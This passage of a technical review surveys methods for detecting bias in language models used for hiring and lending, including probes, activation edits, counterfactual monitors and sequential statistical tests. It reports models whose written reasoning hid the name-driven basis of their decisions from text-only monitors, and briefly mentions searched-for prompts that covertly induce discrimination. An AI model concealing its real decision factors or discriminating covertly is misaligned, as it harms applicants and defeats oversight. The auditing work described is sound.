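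Sun and colleagues compared this method with three simpler detectors. The hidden-state baseline is an ordinary linear probe on activations from middle and late layers. The perplexity baseline uses how improbable the possible answers are under the model. The attention baseline uses how strongly the answer's tokens draw on the words that name a group. The 6,994 test questions came from the parts of BBQ about age, disability, gender and nationality. The table gives the mean AUC for two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

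| Detector | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroCogMap | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Perplexity | 0.883 | 0.733 |
| Attention | 0.534 | 0.569 |

The 270 clusters improved on the ordinary probe by only 0.001.

As in Li and colleagues' system, stereotyped answers are generally labelled biased, and "unknown" or other non-stereotyped answers are labelled fair. But here the detectors read the activations of the finished answer. If most of the fair answers were "unknown", a probe could score almost perfectly by recognising an expression of uncertainty, which is also visible in the text. The comparison can't rule this out because it included no detector that read only the wording of the answer. NeuroCogMap's results on factual questions make this explanation more plausible. The wording of a factual answer usually doesn't reveal whether it is true, and the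 mean AUC for detecting false answers was 0.681 in the smaller model and 0.840 in the larger.

Sun and colleagues trained and tested each detector on one model and one category of bias, so the scores don't show whether a detector trained on questions about age would work on questions about nationality. They also shuffled the questions before dividing them into training and test sets. BBQ produces many questions from each template by changing a few details, so the training data probably contained near-copies of the test questions.

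The clusters seem to influence the answers somewhat. When Sun and colleagues strengthened the clusters more active in fair answers and weakened those more active in biased ones, the smaller model's share of fair answers rose from 58% to 85%. In the larger model, which already gave fair answers more than 80% of the time, the share rose slightly in two categories and fell in the other two.

### Comparing concepts instead of answers

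Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, avoid labelled answers altogether. Their method, BiasLens, measures whether a model associates a target concept, such as "doctor", more closely with one reference concept than with another, such as "male" and "female". It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes sentences about the concept. At each layer of the model under study, a linear classifier learns to separate these sentences from random web text, and its weights give a direction for the concept.
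2. The model reads a neutral prompt. At each layer, the software moves the activation along the concept's direction until the classifier is 99.9% confident that the concept is present.
3. A sparse autoencoder converts the final activations, with and without this change, into features. After scaling both sets of features to a standard size, the difference between them is the concept's vector, C.
4. The bias score compares the angles between the vectors: |cos(C(doctor), C(male)) − cos(C(doctor), C(female))|.

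The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If "doctor" had a cosine of 0.62 with "male" and 0.55 with "female", the score would be 0.07. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the score would be the same if the two cosines were swapped.

The method doesn't require anyone to write a test set, but it still depends on labels. If GPT-4o's sentences about doctors mostly described men, the direction for "doctor" would partly be a direction for "male", and the score would include some of GPT-4o's own bias. The user also has to decide which associations are objectionable, since any competent model should place "pregnant" closer to "female" than to "male".

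Gao and colleagues compared the scores with established tests of model behaviour and reported rank correlations above 0.85, where 1 would mean that both methods rank the cases identically. This is encouraging, given the earlier warning that bias in embeddings can be a poor predictor of bias in an application. But a correct ranking doesn't show how large a gap is, such as the one between 45% and 41.25%.

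BiasLens measures an association in the model as a whole, which is closer to a disposition than to an output, so it also doesn't score individual responses. Its score doesn't depend on who applies for a job, so it can't be used to work out an employer's invitation rates.

### The purity law

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse probes with a simpler label, namely which of two groups a text is about. Such a probe can easily separate "He is a doctor" from "She is a doctor" because the pronoun marks the group. Most real text contains no such marker, and Hai and Li work out how much this lowers the probe's AUC.

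Their formula uses three quantities:

- α, the purity, is the share of texts that contain a marker of the group.
- s, the separation, is the distance between the two groups' average activations in marked texts. The unit is the standard deviation within a group, along the direction that separates the groups best.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98.

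They assume that the activations of marked texts form two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread, one for each group. Unmarked texts form a third cluster halfway between them and contain no information about the label. The highest AUC that a probe can reach is then

AUC(α) = α² × Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) × Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

AUC is the probability that the probe correctly ranks two random texts, one from each group, and the three terms cover the three possible cases. Both texts contain a marker with probability α². Their average scores are then s apart, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). Only one text contains a marker with probability 2α(1 − α). The average scores are then s/2 apart, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)). Neither text contains a marker with probability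 (1 − α)², and the probability of a correct ranking is then 1/2.

When s is large, both values of Φ are practically 1, and the formula reduces to

AUC(α) = 1 − (1 − α)²/2.

If 30% of the texts contain a marker, both texts are marked in 9% of pairs, exactly one in 42%, and neither in 49%. The probe correctly ranks the 51% of pairs with at least one marked text and half of the remaining 49%, which gives 0.51 + 0.245 = 0.755. Hai and Li prove that, under their assumptions, this limit applies to every classifier, not only linear probes.

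If every text contains a marker, the AUC is Φ(s/√2), which already exceeds 0.997 when s is 4. A score of 1.000 therefore shows that the groups are well separated but not by how much, so it can't be used to rank models.

### When finding nothing means too little data

An auditor who trains such a probe and gets an AUC near 0.5 might conclude that the model contains no information about the group. To check whether the data could support this conclusion, the auditor has to know how much AUC varies by chance. If the scores are unrelated to the groups, and the test set contains n₊ texts from one group and n₋ from the other, the standard deviation of the measured AUC is

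σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12 × n₊ × n₋)).

With 150 texts from each group, σ₀ is about 0.033. Let δ be the false-alarm rate that the auditor accepts, γ the acceptable chance of missing a real signal, and z(q) the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. The signal is detectable if

AUC(α) − 0.5 ≥ (z(1 − δ) + z(1 − γ)) × σ₀.

The smallest share of marked texts that meets this condition is the detection threshold, α*. When the groups are weakly separated, Hai and Li approximate it as

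α* ≈ 2.05 × (z(1 − δ) + z(1 − γ))/(s × √n),

where n is the total number of test texts. With s = 1, n = 300, a 5% false-alarm rate and an even chance of detection, the threshold is about 20%.

This approximation underestimates the threshold when the separation is large. It gives 2% for s = 10, but the true threshold is between 5% and 6%, because beyond a certain point more separation no longer raises the AUC. The table gives thresholds from the exact condition for well-separated groups, again with a 5% false-alarm rate.

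| Test texts | Marked share for a 50% chance of detection | Marked share for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16% |
| 300 | 6% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 5% |

Suppose an auditor has 300 job applications, half from each group, and knows every applicant's group from a separate questionnaire. Only six (2%) mention the group, and nothing else in the applications is related to it. Even if the model's activations separated those six perfectly, the expected AUC would be 0.52, while the test requires about 0.555. The auditor would find nothing about 85% of the time, and would need about 5,300 applications for an 80% chance of detection. Hai and Li therefore recommend describing a null result below the threshold as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

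These thresholds are for an ideal probe. On artificial data, probes trained on examples needed about 2 to 2.5 times as large a share of marked texts.

Cross-validation, which uses every text for testing in turn, makes a probe's scores slightly dependent on each other. In simulations with no signal, the AUC varied 17% to 31% more than the formula predicts, so Hai and Li multiply σ₀ by 1.4. An earlier version of their test counted five reshufflings of the same data as five independent experiments, and it raised false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%.

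### Six models and four attributes

Hai and Li tested the theory on gender, race, religion and age. For each attribute, they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differed only in the marker, such as "man" and "woman", and 680 neutral sentences about a "person" or "individual". They gave the neutral sentences random labels. When dividing the data, they kept all sentences with the same context together so that a probe could not succeed by remembering a context from training.

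They ran each probe first on marked sentences alone, then on 300 sentences, 30% of which were marked. The ranges in the table cover the four attributes.

| Model | Parameters | Separation s | AUC, all marked | AUC, 30% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 10.4–18.8 | 1.000 | 0.699–0.713 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 14.2–27.8 | 1.000 | 0.702–0.728 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 16.4–33.3 | 1.000 | 0.691–0.716 |
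| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 18.7–39.8 | 1.000 | 0.715–0.729 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 13.3–25.1 | 1.000 | 0.671–0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 8.3–18.5 | 1.000 | 0.686–0.722 |

In every case, the AUC fell from 1.000 to between 0.67 and 0.73, although the model had not changed. The law predicts a maximum of about 0.755, and the probes scored somewhat lower because they were trained on only 300 sentences. When Hai and Li varied the share of marked sentences, the law's predictions for a typical model and attribute were off by 0.015 on average. More complex classifiers lowered the median AUC, by 0.015 for a small neural network and 0.068 for a support vector machine.

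The sentences were artificially regular, which made the groups look further apart than they would in ordinary writing. When a language model paraphrased the sentences, the separation fell by about half or more, but the AUC on marked text stayed at 0.98 or above.

The assumption that unmarked text contains no information about the group was also false. Hai and Li applied a gender probe trained on marked sentences to neutral sentences about people's occupations. It separated occupations held mostly by men from those held mostly by women with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. This didn't affect the main results because the labels were random. In real job applications, though, occupation and gender are related, so a probe could do better than the purity law allows. It could also misclassify a male nurse or a female engineer.

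A related experiment shows how a probe can learn an accidental pattern in its labels. Hai and Li resampled the training sentences so that gender was correlated with whether a sentence described a profession or a personality trait. On test data without this correlation, the probe's AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615 at the strongest correlation they tried. Results at intermediate correlations were noisy, so the experiment shows that performance drops but doesn't measure the drop precisely.

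### A group marker is not unequal treatment

The main limit of these results is that the probes detect which group a text mentions, not whether the model treats that group differently. A model has to distinguish "he" from "she" to write correct English, so an AUC of 1.000 on such sentences is no evidence of prejudice. If every application stated the applicant's group, a probe could identify the group perfectly in both the even and the uneven model. Hai and Li accept that detecting a marker provides evidence about a model's representations, not about harm to anyone.

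A null result from a large enough sample would be more useful, because a model can't react to information that its activations don't contain. But a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The model could still disadvantage group B by marking down career breaks, since even a weak correlation between career breaks and group membership would affect the invitation rates.

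The models tested are also small or old. Five of Hai and Li's six models date from 2019 or earlier, and the largest of the six has 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues' models are newer but have at most 13 billion. Their detector reads the last token before the model answers, and the model answers immediately. In a current model that reasons at length first, the answer may not be determined at that point.

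Larger models would not solve the problem of labelling unequal treatment. Suppose the employer labels the roughly 294 refusals of strong applicants from group B as biased, and the 330 refusals of strong applicants from group A as fair. A probe that recognised only the applicant's group would then score an AUC of 1.000. It would also flag refusals of group B applicants by a model that treated both groups identically.

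Suppose an ideal detector picked out the roughly 19 refusals in group B that would not have happened if group B had been refused at group A's rate, and gave every other refusal the same score. Its AUC against the employer's labels would be only about 0.53, because it would give the other 275 "biased" refusals the same score as the "fair" ones. The employer would therefore discard it and keep the group detector. Better labels would have to record how much each applicant's chance of an invitation depends on her group, which a single run of the model doesn't provide.

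## Re-running one response with the group signal changed

One run of the model shows what happened to an applicant from group B, but not what would have happened if she had belonged to group A. A monitor that can run the model again can find out by changing only the group signal and comparing the two chances of an invitation. This is the best argument for giving a monitor access to a model's internals, because the monitor can make the comparison for one applicant without waiting for thousands of others to apply.

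The counterfactual effect for an applicant with file x is

effect(x) = P(invite | x, signal for group A) − P(invite | x, signal for group B).

If the model reacts to the group signal, the effect for a strong applicant from group B in the employer's table is 45% − 41.25%, or 3.75 percentage points. When one word determines the decision, the monitor can read both probabilities directly, so two runs are enough. If it saw only the finished letters, it would need about 2,700 letters with each signal to detect the difference for this one applicant. It would also need many runs if the model reasons before deciding, because the chance of an invitation changes as the model writes.

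### Two ways to change the signal

The monitor can change the signal in the prompt, for example by replacing the applicant's name. Researchers have long tested human employers this way, and the method requires no access to activations. But other details in a file also suggest a group, and the model may notice the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about applications that differed only in the name. When the purpose of the audit was transparent, the models nearly always recognised it.

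The other option is to edit the activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, use a method called affine editing. Applied to a single applicant, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model on two sets of texts that match except for the group, and average the activations at one layer. Call the averages r(A) and r(B).
2. Subtract r(B) from r(A), divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction u.
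3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along u: b = ½(r(A)·u + r(B)·u).
4. Run the applicant's file again and replace each activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.
5. Compare the probability of "invite" with and without the edit.

Suppose group A's average lies at 4 along u and group B's at −2, so b is 1. If an applicant from group B has an activation at −2.5 along u, the monitor moves it to 1 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The model then processes her file as if she belonged to neither group in particular. To estimate how the model would treat her as a member of group A, the monitor could move the activation to 4 instead.

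The texts in step 1 must differ only in the group. If the employer used its own applicants, 60% of group A's files would be strong and 50% of group B's. The direction u would then point partly towards strong files, so the edit would also change how strong the application appears.

### Gaps in hiring that disappear after an edit

Karvonen and Marks tested affine editing on real résumés for IT jobs. They gave each résumé different names and pronouns and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With simple prompts, the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than two points in all four open models. Adding a company's name, locations and a description of its culture raised the gap in one of these models, Mistral Small, to 11 points. The largest gap in the study was 12 points when averaged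 over the four wordings, but gaps reached 15 points for some combinations of model, context and wording.

The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They stayed about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase about diversity from the company's description.

The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet was given the same résumé under two names and accepted "Tamika Williams", whose government experience it considered transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which this model's decision changed with the name or pronouns and found no mention of either race or gender, so a monitor that read only the text would have had nothing to flag.

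Affine editing reduced the gaps to under one point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions using short invented scenarios, not the résumés, so the edit worked on text quite different from the text used to find them. These results are good evidence that the directions captured most of what had shifted the decisions.

But the edit also changed decisions for reasons other than correcting bias. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67% after it, a rise of 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's rate would raise the average by only 6 points. Gemma 3 12B also lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while the other three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1.

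A monitor that compared an edited run with the original could mistake a general shift like this for an effect of the applicant's group. It would be safer to edit the same file twice, once towards each group, and compare the two edited runs, because side effects that both edits share would cancel out.

Other studies disagree about which groups models favour:

- Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.
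- *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the racial gap in OpenAI's models went from 2.12 points in favour of white candidates in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024. Its 2026 results show no significant gap.
- *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advertisement could give non-white candidates an advantage, while coded language about "cultural fit" could put them at a disadvantage.
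- Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons in hiring, lending and medical triage. None showed a significant demographic effect after correction for the number of tests.

A monitor should therefore look for effects in both directions. It should also re-run the employer's actual prompt, because a result from a simpler prompt may not hold for the real one.

### Encoding a group is not the same as using it

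A model can encode an applicant's group even when the group doesn't affect its decision. For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10.

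The activations did differ. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the activations for each white name from those for its matched Black name and averaged the results. The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They describe the growth as the model amplifying the racial signal. But the difference was about 1% of the activations' size both in the middle of the network and near the end, so much of the growth between those points seems to come from the activations getting larger overall.

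Repeating the analysis with pairs of two white names or two Black names produced much smaller differences, so the main result was not just an effect of changing any name. A probe could probably use the signal to identify applications with Black names, but it would be wrong to call all the decisions on those applications biased.

The signal may also be hard to find with standard tools. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers with sparse autoencoders and found no feature that represented race. They suggest that the model spreads the information over many features, or that their autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

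Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a feature associated with race in two Gemma 2 models. They trained a probe to predict patients' race from hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned race. The most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and to some conditions that are more common among Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Used alone, it separated Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

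This feature affected the smaller model's output in a simple task. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. The share fell to 64% when they told the model to avoid stereotypes, and to 46% when they set the race feature to zero.

In more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes, editing the feature had little effect. Changing the stated race in a note shifted the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no" by 0.15 to 0.51, depending on the task. Yet setting all the identified race-related features to zero changed that difference by less than 3%, so race was affecting the answer mostly through other parts of the activations. A model may therefore still be using the group when an edit has no effect, because the edit may have missed the relevant part of the activations.

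### When the edit is larger than any real difference

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, by producing an effect that never occurs in normal use. Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference μ between Black and white names at a given layer and added a multiple of it to the activation h:

h′ = h + αμ for an edit towards Black names, or h − αμ for an edit towards white names.

The values of α went up to 40. Among 100 new pairs, the model approved 32 applications with white names. At an α of 40, editing these towards Black names in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. The reverse edit, applied to denied applications with Black names, produced few approvals. Qwen2.5 14B showed the opposite pattern, with edits changing the most decisions for Black names.

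Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the asymmetry as a hidden bias in one direction. That is possible, but the edited applications may also have differed in how close they were to the threshold. An application denied for a very low credit score would be hard to turn into an approval with any edit.

The size of the edit is a bigger problem. Changing the name shifts the activations by about 1% of their size on average, so an α of 40 shifts them by about 40%. Suppose that changing the group signal in the employer's model lowers the logit for "invite" by 0.01. A strong applicant's chance of an invitation would fall from 45% to 44.75%, which hardly matters. If the effect grew in proportion to the edit, an edit forty times as large would lower the logit by 0.4 and the chance to about 35%. An auditor who used the larger edit would report a drop of about ten points, when the applicant's actual drop is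 0.25 points.

The placebo tests only partly address this. Edits based on two names from the same racial group changed far fewer decisions, but the difference vectors for those pairs were shorter, so the same α produced a smaller edit. A random vector as long as the racial one would be a stricter control. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits disrupted the output so much that the two permitted answers together received less than half the probability.

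The healthcare study has a similar problem. Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the race feature while a model judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. This difference suggests a harmful association, and none of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. But Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the edit partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the increases of 51 and 80 points are not estimates of how much race affects these answers in ordinary use.

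In real networks, the effect of an edit may not be proportional to its size. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common edits, including ones based on average differences, often produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part, but it can be misleading if the edit activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, because the decision may change for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works.

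Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the ordinary test prompts but could respond to edited activations, so Liu and Chen knew which edits had worked only because of the pathways. One task was to edit a model's activations so that it would continue a sentence about a king with "she" instead of "he".

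On that task, two common measures of how far an edited activation lies from natural ones had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance. A better test kept the neurons in later layers within their normal range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway had pushed individual neurons outside that range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

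Liu and Chen also looked for this problem in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In one grammar task on Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30%, but those edits were designed to avoid the main signal. Hidden pathways may therefore be rare for straightforward edits, though these tests could not detect every kind.

Large edits can still reveal a security risk. Tripathy and Buckmann had a second language model search for instructions that would make the mortgage model less favourable to applicants with Black names. Some of the instructions it found created large gaps without explicitly asking for racial discrimination. A small amount of extra training could also make the model discriminate. A bank should take these results seriously if other people can change its prompts or retrain its model, but they are not evidence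 that the bank has treated any applicant unfairly under its normal prompt.

### When the two kinds of edit disagree

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, propose a more careful way to choose the size of an edit. They first remove the existing group signal from an activation, as affine editing does, and then add back a controlled amount:

h′ = (h − ρv̂) + λv.

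Here v is the direction for the group, v̂ is v scaled to length one, and ρ is how far the activation lies from a neutral average along that direction. They vary λ from −1 to 1, a range they scale using example texts, and fit a straight line to the model's output, whose slope is the sensitivity score. A slope of 5 points means that moving from neutral to one end of the range changes the output by about 5 points.

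In one test, models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were bad credit risks. Changing the stated gender from male to female lowered the average risk Llama 3.1 8B assigned by only 0.7 points, but the activation edits gave a slope of −5.1 points. To check whether the larger effect was real, Cyberey and colleagues inserted first names instead of stating the gender. With names used almost exclusively by women or by men, the difference was −4.3 points.

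The two scores are on different scales, since the slope covers only half the range from one gender to the other. The result still supports the activation edits, because ordinary text could produce an effect that the first prompt test had missed. The edits also barely changed the influence of other factors, such as credit history.

The results for race were less consistent. Models decided whether to convict a defendant when the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model convicted when the signal was Black instead of white. For the activation edits, it shows the slope.

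| Model | Dialect changed in the prompt | Race stated in the prompt | Activation edit, direction from dialect | Activation edit, direction from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul 7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Every model convicted less often when the prompt stated that the defendant was Black, but more often when the edit moved the activations towards the Black end of the range. Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two activation edits agree with each other better than the two prompt edits do, but this doesn't necessarily make the activation edits more accurate. No test like the one with first names confirmed their results here, and in three of the four models both prompt edits changed the conviction rate in the opposite direction.

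One explanation is that a model may become more lenient when race is stated explicitly but react differently to a way of speaking that it associates with the same group. The group would then have no single effect on the decision, so a monitor would have to report which signal it changed.

### Splitting the gap of six points

Even if all these problems were solved and the monitor could measure the exact counterfactual effect for every applicant, the average effect would not equal the gap between the two groups' invitation rates.

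Of group B's 60 missing invitations, 37.5 reflect file strength and 22.5 reflect treatment, which makes 3.75 and 2.25 points of the 6-point gap. Economists call this kind of split an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Let q(A, s) be the share of group A's files with strength s, and r(A, s) the rate at which the model invites them. Then

gap = Σ [q(A, s) − q(B, s)] × r(A, s) + Σ q(B, s) × [r(A, s) − r(B, s)],

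with both sums running over strong and weak files. The first sum is 0.1 × 45% − 0.1 × 7.5% = 3.75 points. The second is 0.5 × 3.75 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 2.25 points.

If the model reacts to the group signal, the second sum is the average counterfactual effect among group B's applicants. Half of them have strong files and would gain 3.75 points if the signal were changed, and the other half would gain 0.75. Editing the group signal can't recover the first sum, because the edit doesn't change how strong any file is. If a model ignored the group completely, every counterfactual effect would be zero, but the model could still invite 30% of one group and 24% of the other.

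The split also depends on which group's files the auditor uses. Group A's applicants would lose 2.55 points on average if given the signal for group B, because more of their files are strong. The other 3.45 points would then be attributed to file strength. Either split is valid, but the auditor should state which group's applicants were averaged.

An average can also hide effects that differ between applicants. Wang and colleagues found that models gave more credit for the same general skills when a candidate was female, Black or disabled, but also penalised these candidates more when information about work experience was missing. The two effects could cancel out in an average even if group membership affected almost every candidate.

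The second part of the gap might not come from the group signal. Suppose the model invites 46.5% of strong applicants without a career break and 31.5% of those with one, whatever their group. If 10% of group A's strong applicants and 35% of group B's have a career break, the model will invite 45% of group A's strong applicants and 41.25% of group B's, as in the table, even though changing only the group signal would have no effect.

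Editing the career-break signal would show that a break lowers a strong applicant's chance by 15 points. To work out how much this contributes to the gap, the monitor would also need to know how common breaks are in each group, which it can't learn from one file.

### Proxies, and whether file strength is fair

A career break is a proxy, a detail related to a person's group that doesn't name it. Colleges can be proxies too. Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and added membership of a college alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

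Editing the race direction greatly reduced this gap, even though Karvonen and Marks had not used colleges to find the direction. The models had therefore probably inferred race from the college. Changing only the name in the prompt would not have removed this signal.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied proxies for ethnicity and gender in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 anonymous résumés to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. Models could identify both almost perfectly. Languages revealed ethnicity, while activities and hobbies revealed the most about gender. Across 18 models, résumés suggesting Chinese or white men generally did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women often did worst.

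Some of these details could be relevant to the job; Tan and colleagues acknowledge that robotics club membership may suggest technical interest. To test whether relevance explained the results, they also changed only the stated language, for jobs with no language requirement. The version listing Chinese won most often in all four models tested. Relevance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the test doesn't settle whether an employer may value robotics club membership.

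An activation edit can't settle that question either. If the edit changes only the inferred group, it doesn't change any value the model gives to robotics. If the direction for gender overlaps with the direction for technical interest, the edit changes both, and the measured effect will include some of the value the model gives to the skill. Someone has to decide which influences are legitimate before the monitor can test for the others.

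The same is true of file strength. The employer's table lists the 3.75 points from file strength separately because a strong applicant could do the job and a weak one could not. A supporter of demographic parity might still object to that part of the gap, particularly if unequal schooling had caused it. In medicine, by contrast, Ahsan and Wallace warn that enforcing equal rates could stop a model from using relevant clinical information. They try to remove the influence of race only where race is irrelevant to the task.

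Real employers also rarely observe strength directly. They infer it from diplomas, job titles and years of experience, which may understate one group's strength. Suppose again that 100 of group B's weak-looking files belong to people who could do the job. Both groups then have 600 qualified applicants, so all 6 points are unequal treatment of equally qualified people. Editing the group signal would still give an average effect of 2.25 points, because the model and the files have not changed.

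## Adding up scores across many responses

Readings from single responses can become evidence about a population if someone keeps them. For each letter, the employer could record the applicant's group and either the decision or the monitor's estimate of the chance of an invitation. After the hiring round closes, the employer can count the invitations and find that group B received 60 fewer. Cano and colleagues note that finite outcomes like these are easy to monitor without any assumptions. But whether the model tends to invite the groups at different rates is a question about probabilities, so the answer needs a margin of error.

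Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an auditor runs an ordinary test, with a 5% false-alarm rate, after every 100 applicants per group. If the model treats the groups equally, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests is about 19%, and it rises with more tests.

### A running estimate with a margin of error

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, describe monitors that update an estimate after every decision. To compare two invitation rates, their algorithm works as follows:

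1. When a decision arrives, record 1 for an invitation or 0 for a refusal under the applicant's group.
2. As soon as both groups have an unused record, take one from each and subtract: y = x(A) − x(B). The result is 1, 0 or −1.
3. Update the average of all n differences so far: m(n) = ((n − 1) × m(n − 1) + y)/n.
4. Report the interval m(n) ± ε(n).

If one group applies more often, its unused records accumulate. Their order doesn't matter, so the monitor stores only the number of invitations and refusals, and draws a record at random when it needs one to form a pair. In the experiments, each update took less than a millisecond.

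The choice of ε depends on how the employer will use the interval. For a single check at a time fixed in advance, Henzinger and colleagues use

ε(n) = √(2 × ln(2/δ)/n),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 5% and 1,000 pairs, the margin is 8.6 percentage points. But they prove that if someone keeps checking an interval of this kind forever, it will at some point exclude the true value with probability 1. The average of a fair coin's tosses settles down slightly too slowly to stay inside.

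An interval that is safe under endless checking has to be wider. Theirs is

ε(n) = (1/n) × √(1.064 × v × (2 × ln(π × ln(v)/√6) + ln(2/δ))), with v = 4n.

With 95% probability, this interval contains the true gap at every check, including all future ones. After 1,000 pairs the margin is 18.9 points, so an observed gap of six points would be far from conclusive. The margin shrinks to six points only after about 10,500 pairs. The margin is so wide partly because it has to cover the most variable differences possible, and the employer's differences vary much less.

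The guarantee assumes that each group has a fixed chance of an invitation and that earlier decisions don't affect later ones. This is reasonable if applicants arrive independently from the same pool and nobody updates the model. But if strong applicants tend to arrive in waves, successive decisions are related through a factor the monitor doesn't measure. Henzinger and colleagues have a more general monitor for such cases, but it requires a known limit on how long past events keep influencing the system, and the margin grows with the square root of that limit.

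### Betting against a fair model

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, approach the problem as a game. An imaginary gambler doubts that the model is fair. She starts with $1 and bets on each pair of applicants before seeing the decisions. Her money then changes according to

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (x(A) − x(B))).

She chooses the stake λ, between −½ and ½, using only earlier results. A positive stake is a bet that the model favours group A. If the invitation rates are equal, the multiplier averages 1, so no strategy is expected to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If she reaches $20, the auditor can reject equal rates with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checked the results or why they stopped.

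Suppose the gambler tests the uneven model, which invites 30% of group A and 24% of group B, and always stakes 15% of her wealth. Her wealth grows by 15% in the 22.8% of pairs where the model invites only the applicant from group A, shrinks by 15% in the 16.8% where it invites only the applicant from group B, and stays the same in the rest. She reaches $20 after about 670 pairs on average, and about 80% of the time she reaches it within the employer's 1,000 pairs.

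This gambler already knows the best stake. The actual method starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it based on the differences seen so far, so detection takes longer. The expected detection time is at most proportional to (1/Δ²) × ln(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the gap, so halving the gap more than quadruples this upper bound.

The gambler can bet on any number from 0 to 1 instead of a decision, including the chance of an invitation that a monitor reads from the model's activations. With exact readings and a stake of ½, she would reach $20 after about 140 pairs. This is the clearest way response-level scores could help detect population-level bias. But if the monitor overestimates one group's chances, she would win or lose money because of that error rather than because of how the model treats the groups.

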